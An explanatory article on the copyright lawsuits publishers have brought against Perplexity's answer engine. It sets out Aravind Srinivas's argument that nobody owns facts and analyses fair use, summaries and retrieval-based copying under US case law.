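# Aravind Srinivas on copyright, publisher lawsuits and fair use

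## Perplexity's answer engine and the publishers' lawsuits

Aravind Srinivas is the co-founder and chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco company that set out in 2022 to build an AI alternative to web search. He earned a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley and worked at OpenAI before starting the company.

Perplexity calls its product an "answer engine". It answers questions with a short piece of prose and linked sources, instead of the list of links that a search engine returns. Much of the material in those answers comes from journalism, and since October 2024 newspapers, a broadcaster and two reference publishers have sued, claiming that Perplexity copies their work unlawfully. Srinivas replies that nobody owns facts, that the company's use of articles is lawful, and that publishers should get a share of revenue. Srinivas, Perplexity's spokespeople and its lawyers make overlapping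 but not always identical arguments.

### How a question becomes an answer

The answer engine uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and passes them to a large language model, which writes the answer from them. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), a brief dated 17 April, repeats the four steps that the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune describe in their complaints. The company's lawyers do not dispute this outline in the brief, but that is not an admission, because a defendant who asks a court to dismiss a claim has to argue as if the plaintiff's facts were true.

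Suppose a user wants to know what the Federal Reserve decided about interest rates yesterday.

1. *Prompt.* The service receives the question.
2. *Retrieval.* It finds material on the rate decision, perhaps five or six news reports from that afternoon.
3. *Combination.* It joins the text of those reports to the question, which makes one long input.
4. *Generation.* A language model takes the combined input and produces a reply in ordinary prose, with links to the reports.

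Input copying means copying articles in order to crawl, index or feed them to a model. It can begin before a user asks a question, because retrieval needs an index to search. The Times and the Tribune allege that Perplexity filled its index by crawling and scraping their sites with its own bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, and with other companies' crawlers, and that it also used databases of pages scraped by third parties. Fetching a page afresh at the retrieval step would make another copy, as would placing the article's text in the model's input at the combination step. Users do not see any of this copying, and the publishers' input claim does not depend on how the answer is worded, because an answer without one borrowed sentence could still rest on copied articles.

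Output copying, the reproduction of protected wording or structure in the answer itself, can happen only at the generation step. An answer that gives the new rate, the vote and the date in fresh words uses only facts, which copyright does not protect. If it repeats several paragraphs of a single report nearly word for word, it has probably copied protected expression. A long, close summary is harder to classify, and the parties disagree about it.

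The publishers say copied answers turn up often. Their examples do not show how often, because according to the brief they come from prompts that point to a particular article, either by asking for its first five paragraphs, its contents or a detailed summary, or by including its title. Some of these prompts went through Sonar, the interface developers use to connect their own software to Perplexity. The interest-rate question above is a different kind of request, so the brief's examples are weak evidence of how much copied wording a typical answer to it would contain.

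### What a publisher has to prove

In an American copyright case, the plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work. To prove copying, it must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the protectable parts of the original, which a court judges by comparing the two side by side. Courts in New York also require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act caused the copy. Most of Perplexity's argument for dismissing the output claims relies on that requirement. The owner of a US work must also register it with the Copyright Office before suing over it.

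These rules narrow the output claims considerably. By Perplexity's count, the newspapers point to a specific infringing answer for only eleven registered works, six from the Tribune and five from the Times. The Times alone says that Perplexity infringed millions of works. The brief's figures are inconsistent, because it puts the Tribune registrations without an example at 3,234 out of 3,245 but names only six exceptions, which would leave 3,239. For input copying, similarity is hardly in doubt if a whole article is in an index, but the publisher must show that Perplexity put it there. Most of the evidence for that is in the company's own logs and code.

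A defendant who has copied can still win by proving fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the Copyright Act names four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new or merely takes the place of the original;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, where factual writing such as news gets thinner protection than fiction;
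- the amount and importance of the part taken, in relation to the whole work;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, and no single factor automatically decides the matter. Perplexity's lawyers call fair use a core issue in the April brief, but they leave the argument for a later stage, when both sides will have gathered evidence.

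### The Times letter and the Dow Jones suit

The dispute with the New York Times began in letters, in which Srinivas told the newspaper that Perplexity was not training foundation models and did not use crawled articles to fine-tune models that others had trained. On 2 October 2024 the Times's outside law firm wrote to him personally, under the heading *Your Unlawful Use of New York Times Content*, and said that this missed the complaint (Rothwell Figg, 2024). The Times objected to RAG, which Srinivas's letter had not mentioned, and to the resulting summaries, which it regarded as substitutes for its articles. The exchange is an early example of a recurring problem in the wider argument, where denials about training do not answer complaints about retrieval.

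Rothwell Figg also wrote that the Times had disallowed PerplexityBot in February 2024 in its robots.txt, the file that lists pages automated crawlers should not fetch, and had blocked the bot outright in April. Srinivas had said that Perplexity no longer used third-party crawlers that ignored such files. But according to the lawyers, Times material was still appearing in the service on the day of the letter. They asked how it got there, including whether it came through Microsoft's Bing index.

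The Times demanded that Perplexity immediately stop all unauthorised access to and use of Times content, and that it reply in writing by 30 October with the information requested and a decision on whether it would comply. The lawyers also told Perplexity to preserve evidence. Their list covered crawler records, prompts and outputs, click-through rates, and Perplexity's own attempts to license content, which are probably the issues they expected to fight over.

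Srinivas told the Wall Street Journal that month that Perplexity would respond by the deadline and that he had no interest in being anyone's antagonist. The Times sued fourteen months later.

Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, and NYP Holdings, which publishes the New York Post, sued first. The two companies, both owned by Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, filed their complaint in the federal court for the Southern District of New York on 21 October 2024, nine days before the Times's deadline. They alleged that Perplexity had copied their articles on a massive scale into its RAG index, and that its answers sometimes reproduced articles in full or in part. In one example, a subscriber to the paid version, Perplexity Pro, asked for the full text of a New York Post article and got it word for word. The suit initially covered 326 registered works and later covered 336.

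The publishers also made a trademark claim over invented text, which language models sometimes produce. They gave examples of answers that cited a Journal or Post article for information it did not contain, and argued that putting their names on invented text would confuse readers about its source and damage those names. Copyright's fair use doctrine is not a defence to this claim. The publishers therefore object both to answers that follow their articles too closely and to answers that depart from them but still carry their brands. Fixing the first problem can worsen the second, because a model that paraphrases more freely has more room to make errors.

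The publishers said they had written to Perplexity in July 2024 to raise the legal issues and offer to discuss a licence, and that Perplexity had never replied. Perplexity said in a post that week, when Srinivas also appeared at the Journal's technology conference, that it had replied the day the letter came. The infringement claim does not depend on whether Perplexity replied, but notice of a complaint can matter if a court has to decide whether infringement was wilful, because wilfulness raises the damages it may award.

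Perplexity first asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction in New York, or else to transfer it to northern California, where the company has its headquarters. In *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2025) refused both requests on 21 August 2025. She found that the court had jurisdiction because Perplexity had registered to do business in New York, rented an office and employed staff there, including its chief strategy officer, and aimed advertising at New Yorkers. She also found that the place where Perplexity had developed its product weighed slightly in favour of a transfer, but not enough to override the publishers' choice of their home court.

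Perplexity also argued that the case belonged in California because its terms of service require users to bring disputes there, and the publishers had used the service to generate their examples. Failla rejected this because the publishers had used it only to investigate possible infringement of their own work. She also let them keep their claims over ten works they had registered after first filing suit.

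The publishers won that round completely, but Failla did not decide whether Perplexity had infringed their copyrights or whether fair use would excuse it. She took their factual allegations as true, as she had to at that stage. The case then went into discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks copyright suits against AI companies, Dow Jones asked the judge to make Perplexity open its source code to inspection. Perplexity disputed the code's relevance, and the two sides later agreed on a protocol for source code.

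### The later suits and where they stand

By June 2026 publishers had brought around six cases against Perplexity and about a dozen against OpenAI, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), a running count in the trade magazine Press Gazette. All the American cases below are in the same Manhattan federal court as the Dow Jones suit.

| Plaintiffs | Filed | Court | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 |
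|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, New York Post | 21 October 2024 | New York, Judge Failla | Input and output copying; trademark | Expert discovery was due to close on 19 October 2026; no reported ruling on fair use |
| Nikkei, Asahi Shimbun | 26 August 2025 | Tokyo District Court | Copying and storing articles; false information under the newspapers' names | Pending at last report |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica, Merriam-Webster | 10 September 2025 | New York, Judge Rochon | Input and output copying; trademark | Motion to dismiss part of the case, no reported ruling; discovery runs to 15 March 2027 |
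| Chicago Tribune | December 2025 | New York, Judge Preska | Input and output copying; secondary liability; trademark | Motion to dismiss part of the case, no reported ruling |
| New York Times | 5 December 2025 | New York, Judge Preska | Input and output copying; secondary liability; trademark | Motion to dismiss part of the case, no reported ruling |
| CNN | 28 May 2026 | New York, Judge Preska | Copying of stories, videos and images; trademark | Motion to dismiss part of the case, no reported ruling |

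The Tokyo suit falls under Japanese law, which has exceptions for computer analysis of texts but no general fair-use defence, so a judgment there would not settle the fair-use question in the United States.

In November 2025, Perplexity moved to dismiss the claim over outputs in the Britannica case. It argued that the user who extracts the text is the one who copies it, according to the summary in Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). The discovery date in the table comes from the schedule in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v Perplexity AI*.

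Perplexity moved to dismiss parts of the complaints filed by the Times and the Tribune. Instead of opposing the motion, the newspapers filed amended complaints on 20 March 2026, and Perplexity moved again on 17 April. Besides direct infringement, the newspapers plead secondary liability, which means liability for infringement by someone else, in this case Perplexity's users. They filed their opposition in mid-May, arguing that a company cannot blame its users for what a system does when it built that system with copied news, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

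CNN sued that same month, after licensing talks with Perplexity failed. It says Perplexity copied more than 17,000 stories, videos, images and other items, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026). Like Dow Jones before it, CNN (2026) uses an old Perplexity slogan, "Skip the links", against the company. The slogan is awkward for Perplexity, which may have to argue about market harm, because publishers lose visits when readers skip the links. Perplexity has since asked the court to narrow this suit too, again arguing that it is not responsible for automated replies to users' prompts, as Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reported.

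By early December 2026, no ruling on any of these four motions and no settlement between Perplexity and any of the publishers had been reported, though press coverage can lag behind a court's docket. Two other developments are easily mistaken for such news. News Corp ended an AI copyright dispute on 4 December, on undisclosed terms, but the dispute was with Brave, not Perplexity (Katz, 2026, *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*). A federal judge in New York also held that Perplexity must face claims by the discussion site Reddit, as Mealey's reported in August (*Judge*, 2026), but those claims concern getting round technical barriers to scraping, and Reddit is not a news publisher.

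Perplexity would remain in court even if it won all its pending motions. Its lawyers dispute the input claims in the Times and Tribune cases but say they are not asking Judge Preska to dismiss them, and the company's motion in the Britannica case also challenges claims about outputs. Rulings on these motions would therefore not settle whether Perplexity may copy articles into its index and feed them to a model. Of the American suits, the Dow Jones case looks most likely to produce the first ruling on that question, because its discovery schedule has run out.

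## The claim that nobody can own facts

Perplexity has publicly answered the publishers by arguing that nobody can own facts. Its spokespeople, its lawyers and Srinivas have all made this argument since October 2024, but their versions range from a settled rule of copyright law to an opinion about how knowledge should spread.

### From a press statement to a legal brief

Perplexity spokesperson Sara Platnick made this argument in October 2024 in reply to the Times's letter. According to techyes' *The New York Times warns AI search engine Perplexity*, she said that "no one organization owns the copyright over facts", and that this is why one news organisation can report on a story that another has already covered. Her claim is modest and legally correct, but it doesn't fully address the Times's complaint about the use of its "expressive, carefully written and researched, and edited journalism",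 because copyright does protect expressive writing.

In an angrier blog post on 24 October 2024, three days after Dow Jones sued, Perplexity wrote that publishers would prefer a world where "publicly reported facts are owned by corporations" and nobody could use them without paying a toll. Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024) attributes the passage to the company and Futurism attributes it to Srinivas, so it is safer to treat it as the company's position. Dow Jones had accused Perplexity of copying articles, some of them word for word, which is different from using the facts in them.

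Srinivas went beyond the legal argument at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference, at the end of that month. According to the machine-written summary in Recall's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas on the rush toward an AI-curated web* (2024), he said that facts should be universally distributed and that ownership should not stand in the way. The summary is poor evidence of his exact words, but this seems to be a claim about what ought to happen. The summary also has him accepting that the law may need to change so that intellectual property can move more freely, which would be an odd thing to want if the law already supported him.

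Srinivas made the claim most fully to business students at Stanford, in a talk that McDowell (2025) published in June 2025. The talk probably took place in late 2024, because the interviewer mentions Perplexity's first advertising as that week's news. "No one has a copyright or ownership over truth or facts," Srinivas said. His example was that anybody may repeat that the Times has sued Perplexity, whoever reported it first, although the Times had only sent its letter at that point. He then added that the specific way in which someone writes a thing "has some copyright angle there", which is the other half of the rule and is missing from the company's one-line statements.

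But Srinivas treated that half as OpenAI's problem because, as he had already told the Times, Perplexity does not train models on articles. The distinction between facts and expression does not depend on training. A model can reproduce sentences from an article it never trained on if Perplexity's software puts the article in the model's input.

Perplexity's lawyers opened their brief of 27 February 2026 with the same argument and kept it in the April version. They wrote that the answer engine gives the public "ideas and facts that no one owns", and that the newspapers want to stop it by "monopolizing facts". Their sample questions are how many bedrooms the White House has and how many Vermeer paintings exist. The argument is strongest for questions like these, which have a number for an answer. The lawyers do not ask for dismissal on this ground. In the April brief, they only predict that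 the newspapers will lose the point later, "on a full record". When CNN sued six weeks after that brief, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer repeated the argument to Bloomberg Law, saying, "You can't copyright facts."

### What Feist leaves protected

Both briefs begin with a quotation from *Feist v. Rural*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about a telephone directory. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a list of its subscribers. Feist wanted the listings for a directory that covered a larger area. Rural refused to license them, and Feist copied about 1,300 anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

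The Court held that Feist had not infringed. Copyright requires originality, and nobody originates a subscriber's name or number by recording it. The justices also rejected the older "sweat of the brow" theory, under which hard work in gathering facts could earn copyright in them. This is a problem for publishers, because a newspaper that spends a year on an investigation gets no copyright in the facts it discovers.

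It does get copyright in how it tells the story. That covers the wording and any selection and arrangement of the facts that is at least a little creative, which Rural's alphabetical order was not. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave the example of President Gerald Ford's memoirs. Other writers could repeat the memoirs' historical facts, but Ford could stop them from copying his descriptions of public figures.

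O'Connor took that example, and the "most fundamental axiom" line that Perplexity's lawyers quote at the head of the briefs, from *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985). The Nation magazine had obtained Ford's unpublished manuscript and printed an article that mixed facts with about 300 of his words. It argued that the material was news, but the publisher won.

*Perplexity argues Feist and bedrock principle that facts cannot be copyrighted*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, agrees with Perplexity's reading of Feist and calls the issue contentious. The rule that facts cannot be copyrighted is hardly in dispute, but it is hard to decide when an answer has taken only facts.

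### One paragraph, three answers

Suppose a newspaper in an invented city prints this:

Nobody built the Harrow Street bridge for trucks. On Tuesday morning it carried forty of them, nose to tail, until a crack as wide as a pencil opened above the second pier and Dana Okafor, the city engineer, walked into the road with her arms out. The city closed the bridge within the hour. Repairs will cost $12 million and last until March. The 9,000 people who cross each day will have to take the ring road, where the morning queue was already a mile long.

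A user asks why the bridge is closed. An answer engine could reply with a bare fact:

> The city closed it on Tuesday after a crack opened above one of the piers.

Anyone may state a fact, even if only one newspaper found it out. When there are only a few sensible ways to express a fact, courts will not let an author control it by owning those sentences.

A reworded short summary takes more:

> The bridge has a crack and will stay shut until March. The repair will cost $12 million, and about 9,000 daily users face a detour.

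This summary is probably lawful too. It uses new words and a plainer order, and it leaves out the scene in the road. The newspaper could argue that the summary copies its selection of facts, but almost any reporter would have included the cost, the duration and the number of people affected, so the selection is not very original.

Now a close paraphrase:

Forty trucks crossed the bridge bumper to bumper on Tuesday morning, though it was not designed for trucks. They kept crossing until a pencil-wide crack appeared over the second pier and the city engineer, Dana Okafor, stepped into the traffic with arms spread. The city shut the bridge within an hour. The $12 million repair will run until March, and the bridge's 9,000 daily users must meanwhile take a ring road that already had a mile-long morning queue.

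The paraphrase changes almost every phrase, but it keeps the reporter's choices of the ironic opening, the pencil, the sequence and the queue at the end. Although anyone may report that Okafor walked into the road, a court could well find the paraphrase substantially similar to the original. Perplexity could still argue fair use, but the claim that nobody owns facts would not be enough.

Publishers call an answer like this a substitutive summary, meaning one so detailed or so close to an article that it can replace reading it. But a summary can replace an article without being detailed or close to it. For a commuter who only wants to know when the bridge reopens, the short summary replaces the article just as well, and the newspaper loses the same visit. That loss alone doesn't make the summary an infringing copy.

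### How judges have treated summaries

In the older case law, the company most like an answer engine is Comline, which sold business customers English abstracts of Japanese news stories. Nikkei, which is now suing Perplexity in Tokyo, sued Comline in New York. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the judges in Perplexity's New York cases, found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed and rejected Comline's fair use defence. Translation had changed every word, but the abstracts followed the articles nearly sentence by sentence and kept the facts in the same order.

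The judges in the Comline case cleared an abstract that used about a fifth of its article, but they wrote, "It is not possible to determine infringement through a simple word count" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Cohere loses its partial motion to dismiss*, 2025). Neither of Perplexity's briefs cites the case. The close paraphrase of the bridge story looks a lot like the abstracts Comline sold.

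Perplexity has a better precedent in an April 2025 ruling by Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the newspapers' suits against OpenAI. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, had claimed that ChatGPT's short versions of its articles were unlawful abridgments. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* reported that Stein dismissed that claim with prejudice, so the newsroom cannot plead it again. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) quotes his restatement of the reasoning that October. He wrote that the outputs "merely summarized non-copyrightable elements of the original news article" and differed from it in style, tone, length and sentence structure. That reasoning protects something like the short summary of the bridge closure, but it can't make every abridgment of a news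 story lawful, because Congress gave copyright owners control over abridgments.

Stein's October ruling reached the opposite result in a case about novels. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025), he relied on two ChatGPT outputs about books by George R. R. Martin. He held that a jury could find them substantially similar to Martin's work because they took its setting, plot and characters. According to the ruling, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward*, a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of the original. A summary can therefore infringe without repeating an author's sentences. But the ruling applies poorly to journalism, because Martin invented his plot and characters, and reporters don't invent the facts they report.

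The case most like Perplexity's is the lawsuit by Advance Local Media and other publishers against Cohere, an AI company whose Command models can also retrieve articles and write answers from them. Cohere asked Judge Colleen McMahon to dismiss the claim about substitutive summaries. It argued that Command put abstracted facts into new sentences, and that the results differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, the same list Stein had used.

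On 13 November 2025, Judge McMahon denied Cohere's motion to dismiss. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, she accepted that the facts in the articles were free for anyone to use, and considered only what was original in how the publishers presented them. The publishers had attached 75 examples, and said that 50 contained verbatim copying and 25 mixed it with close paraphrase. In one, a user typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", and Cohere's Command model returned eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with very minor changes.

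With examples like that, Cohere's argument had little chance. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, calls it almost frivolous, but suggests that Cohere may have meant it to cover only the answers without copied text, and that McMahon did not read it that way. She decided only that the claim could go forward, so an AI summary that keeps a news article's structure but shares no sentences with it is still mostly untested. *Nihon Keizai* is probably the best guide to how a New York court would treat such a summary.

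Perplexity's argument that nobody can own facts should cover most short answers, especially ones that draw on several reports, but it weakens as an answer becomes a detailed account of a single article. Srinivas seems to have seen this risk. According to Recall's summary, he said at Disrupt that the company did not intend people to paste in a link and get a summary of the article, and was trying to avoid it. Several of the publishers' examples come from roughly that kind of request. The Times and the Tribune also allege that answers reproduced their text verbatim, which the argument about facts could not justify.

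The argument that nobody can own facts also doesn't cover input copying. To learn when a bridge will reopen, Perplexity's software has to fetch the whole article, including its wording. The legal question for that copying is fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a defunct legal research startup on fair use but stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case.

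### Hot news

Publishers also object that they paid for the reporting and Perplexity did not. American law once gave this objection some force. During the First World War, the International News Service (INS) took Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and wired the news to its own customers. Some of them were in the West, where they could print it before the AP's members did. In *INS v. AP* (1918), the Supreme Court agreed that nobody had a copyright in the news itself, but held that INS could not take a competitor's news while it was still fresh and sell it as its own. Lawyers call this the "hot news" doctrine.

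Little of the hot news doctrine is left. In 1938 the Supreme Court gave up making general common law of this kind, so the doctrine survives only in the law of some states, including New York. Congress later overrode state claims equivalent to copyright, but the Second Circuit kept a narrow exception for hot news in *NBA v. Motorola* (1997), a case about a pager that showed live basketball scores. The plaintiff must have spent money gathering time-sensitive facts, and a direct competitor must be free-riding on that effort so heavily that the plaintiff might no longer have enough reason to gather them. The NBA lost, and in 2011 so did a group of investment banks that had tried to stop the website Theflyonthewall.com from publishing their stock recommendations. The court noted that the site collected the recommendations itself and credited them to the banks.

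An answer engine that summarises an exclusive ten minutes after publication looks more like INS than a basketball pager does, but publishers have had little success with misappropriation claims against AI companies. The Times and the Daily News accused OpenAI and Microsoft of unfair competition by misappropriation, and Judge Stein dismissed those claims with prejudice in an April 2025 opinion (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists copyright preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces such state claims, among the opinion's narrow holdings. The Times and the Tribune plead only copyright and trademark claims against Perplexity.

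### Citing sources

Srinivas also argues that Perplexity treats sources the way scholars and reporters do. He told the Stanford students that the idea came from his doctorate, where he learned that every sentence in a paper needs a citation or it reads like an opinion. He and his colleagues then asked what would happen "if an AI always responded like an academic".

A dispute with Forbes tested this claim in June 2024. Perplexity had just launched Pages, a feature that generates whole reports on a topic, and one report closely followed a Forbes investigation of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. TIME found very similar wording and imagery, and some passages that matched word for word. O'Brien (2024), in *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business*, wrote that the report did not cite Forbes at all, while TIME complained that Pages in general barely or inaccurately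 cited its sources. Randall Lane, the chief content officer of Forbes Media, said that Perplexity was "acting like a media company" and publishing a story that only Forbes had reported. Forbes sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and Condé Nast later did the same.

Srinivas thanked Forbes for raising the issue and said that Pages had some "rough edges". He was firmer with the Associated Press, saying that the product had "never ripped off content from anybody", did not train on other people's content, and was "more of an aggregator" that gave the right attribution. He accepted that Forbes wanted a more prominent credit and said the company had made that change the same day. Copyright protected Forbes's sentences but not the facts it had found out about Schmidt, even if they were exclusive. A more prominent credit would therefore have addressed one of Forbes's grievances, but not any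 copying of its sentences.

The same gap appeared at Disrupt in October, when the journalist Devin Coldewey asked Srinivas how Perplexity defined plagiarism. According to Futurism, he hesitated, some of the audience laughed, and he suggested asking Perplexity. He then said that the company always cites its sources and claims no ownership of the content, and that summarising material from the web and saying where it came from is "exactly how journalists do their job, or academics do their job, or students". The conversation also touched on a study by Copyleaks, which makes plagiarism-detection software. According to Recall's summary, the study found that Perplexity often used 8 to 15 consecutive words from an article and cited it, though not always next to the sentence in question.

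At Stanford, Srinivas said that failing to attribute the source is a core part of plagiarism, so it is very hard to accuse someone who always attributes. He conceded that answers sometimes share more than three or four words in a row with a source, and said the company was doing its best. His argument is a fairly good reply to a charge of plagiarism, at least where the citation is accurate and sits next to the borrowed material, because the plagiarist's offence is mainly dishonesty in letting readers think the work is his own.

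Copyright infringement violates the owner's right to control copying, and crediting the author does not excuse it. A website that posts a whole New Yorker article without permission has probably infringed, even if it avoids plagiarism by naming the author and linking to the original. A student who hands in a chapter of *Middlemarch* as her own work has plagiarised but not infringed, because the copyright expired long ago. Credit is not one of the four fair use factors, though a judge might count it slightly in a defendant's favour when weighing the purpose of the use.

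The comparison with scholars and journalists has the same limit. A reporter who follows up a rival's scoop normally takes the facts, credits the rival and writes her own story, and an answer engine that does this has a strong legal position. If she reprinted most of the rival's paragraphs, a footnote crediting the source would not protect her. Academics also need permission or fair use for long quotations.

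Citations can even help the publishers suing Perplexity. James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer, said in Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets' Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* that the company had probably "shot itself in the foot" by citing its sources, because citations let publishers trace where an answer came from. A link to an article beside a close paraphrase of it is good evidence of actual copying.

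## Fair use and who is responsible for a copied answer

Srinivas distinguishes companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, from companies like Perplexity, which use web pages as live sources. By his account, Perplexity's software looks up pages when someone asks a question and doesn't train any model on them.

A company that trains a model on an article uses the text to adjust the model's internal numbers and can then delete its copy, but an answer engine needs the article available each time a question calls for it.

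If Srinivas describes the company accurately, his distinction removes training copies from the dispute, but Perplexity still has to justify input copying. The distinction also covers only what Perplexity does itself. Perplexity's service relies partly on models that OpenAI and other companies trained on web text, and the Times is suing OpenAI over that training.

Perplexity may even lose some useful precedents by distancing itself from training. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training of models on books was fair use, though Meta won mainly because the authors suing it offered too little evidence of harm. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup compared the model to a reader who learns from books in order to write something different. Perplexity puts an article into a model's input so that the answer can report what the article contains,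 which is harder to describe that way.

The company might also argue that text in a model's input doesn't last long enough to count as a copy. In a 2008 case about the cable company Cablevision, the Second Circuit held that programme data held in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds was too fleeting to count. An answer takes a few seconds to write, so the argument isn't hopeless for the model's input. But it can't cover an index that holds articles for days or months, so Perplexity needs fair use for the index.

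### Search engines and clipping services

Two of the four fair use factors are fairly predictable for an index of news. Published journalism is mostly factual, so the nature of the work slightly favors Perplexity, but judges rarely give this factor much weight. The amount taken favors the publishers, because the software copies whole articles, though a court can excuse this if the purpose requires complete copies and the public sees little of them. Most of the argument will be about the other two factors, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

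Perplexity's best precedent on the purpose of its use is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books so that people could search them. A search showed at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page, and Google permanently blocked parts of every book so that nobody could piece together a full copy. *Fair Use in The United States* (2020) notes that the Second Circuit found "a highly transformative purpose" in the scanning because it enabled a search function. A transformative use adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original.

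*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) also favours search engines. Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models, and Google's image search displayed thumbnails of the photographs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was probably fair use because the thumbnails directed people to information. Perfect 10 also sold reduced images for mobile phones, but it couldn't show that anyone had used Google's thumbnails instead, and the court would not presume harm to those sales.

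In two cases about news monitoring, however, courts rejected the fair use defence. Meltwater scraped news sites and sent its paying customers the headline, the opening and a further excerpt of stories that matched their keywords. When the Associated Press sued, Meltwater called itself a search engine. In 2013 a Manhattan federal judge, Denise Cote, rejected that comparison and its fair use defence. Meltwater's customers clicked through to the AP stories about 0.08% of the time, which made it hard to argue that the excerpts were meant to help people find the articles.

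TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock. Its subscribers could search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued, but did not challenge the search function on appeal. In 2018 the Second Circuit accepted that letting people find and watch clips was somewhat transformative, but it ruled against TVEyes because customers were willing to pay for the clips and Fox was getting none of the money.

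Perplexity falls somewhere between Google Books and these services. Meltwater and TVEyes delivered the original words and pictures, while a typical short Perplexity answer gives facts in new words. But Google Books did not try to tell readers what a book said so that they could do without it. The Supreme Court has since made the first factor harder for Perplexity by holding in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original needs a particular justification, even if it adds something new.

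An index that finds the Harrow Street bridge story and links to it looks a lot like Google's. If Perplexity uses the index to retell the story closely, the index's purpose starts to look like the newspaper's own. So although the publishers plead input and output copying as separate claims, a judge would probably have to look at the answers to decide whether the input copying was fair.

The US Copyright Office made a similar distinction in the prepublication version of its report on generative AI training in May 2025. It considered RAG less likely to be transformative when the purpose is to produce summaries or abridged versions of retrieved works, such as news articles, instead of links to them. Courts don't have to follow the report, but the use it describes is close to what an answer engine does, and Perplexity would need to explain why its short answers are different.

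### The market for news

The slogan "Skip the links" doesn't prove that answers replaced visits to publishers' websites. A reader could take it to mean skipping the chore of going through a page of Google results, which few publishers would defend.

Srinivas replies that people do not come to Perplexity to read the news. This is plausible of most users, who can ask about homework, software or what to buy. But Perplexity also runs Discover, a feed of current stories, which weakens the claim. And a commuter who asks when a bridge will reopen would probably not call that reading the news, but the newspaper that reported it still loses a visit.

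Even a small share of Perplexity's questions could be a large number. If 2% of questions were about the news, a service that answered 100 million a month would handle two million news questions. The effect on publishers depends on how many of the people asking would otherwise have opened an article. Perplexity's lawyers point out that users can click on the links in an answer, but knowing how many do would require click-through figures.

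However, not every lost visit counts against fair use. In the Google Books case, the judges imagined a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and no longer needs the book once a snippet gives the year, 1921. They accepted that the author might lose a sale this way, but the student took a historical fact, which the author didn't own. Perplexity can make the same argument about the bridge. The publishers need to show that answers take readers away by using protected expression, or that Perplexity's unpaid copying damages a market for licences.

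### Ross, OpenAI and the US government

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the legal research startup Ross had not made fair use of headnotes from Westlaw, its much larger rival. Headnotes are short statements of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Ross's contractors used thousands of them to write questions for about 25,000 training memos, each with four to six passages from court opinions as possible answers. The appeal concerned 2,243 headnotes.

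Ross's customers typed in a question and got passages from public court opinions, but never saw a headnote. Ross argued that this made its use different from Westlaw's, but the judges looked at the copying's ultimate purpose. Both companies used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Perplexity's users don't see its input copying either, but after the Ross ruling that is a weak defence by itself.

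The court also distinguished Ross from Google Books. As Brinsa explains, Google's search could lead readers to buy a book, while Ross sent nobody to Westlaw and openly hoped to replace it. Perplexity links to its sources, so it has an argument that Ross lacked, at least if people use the links.

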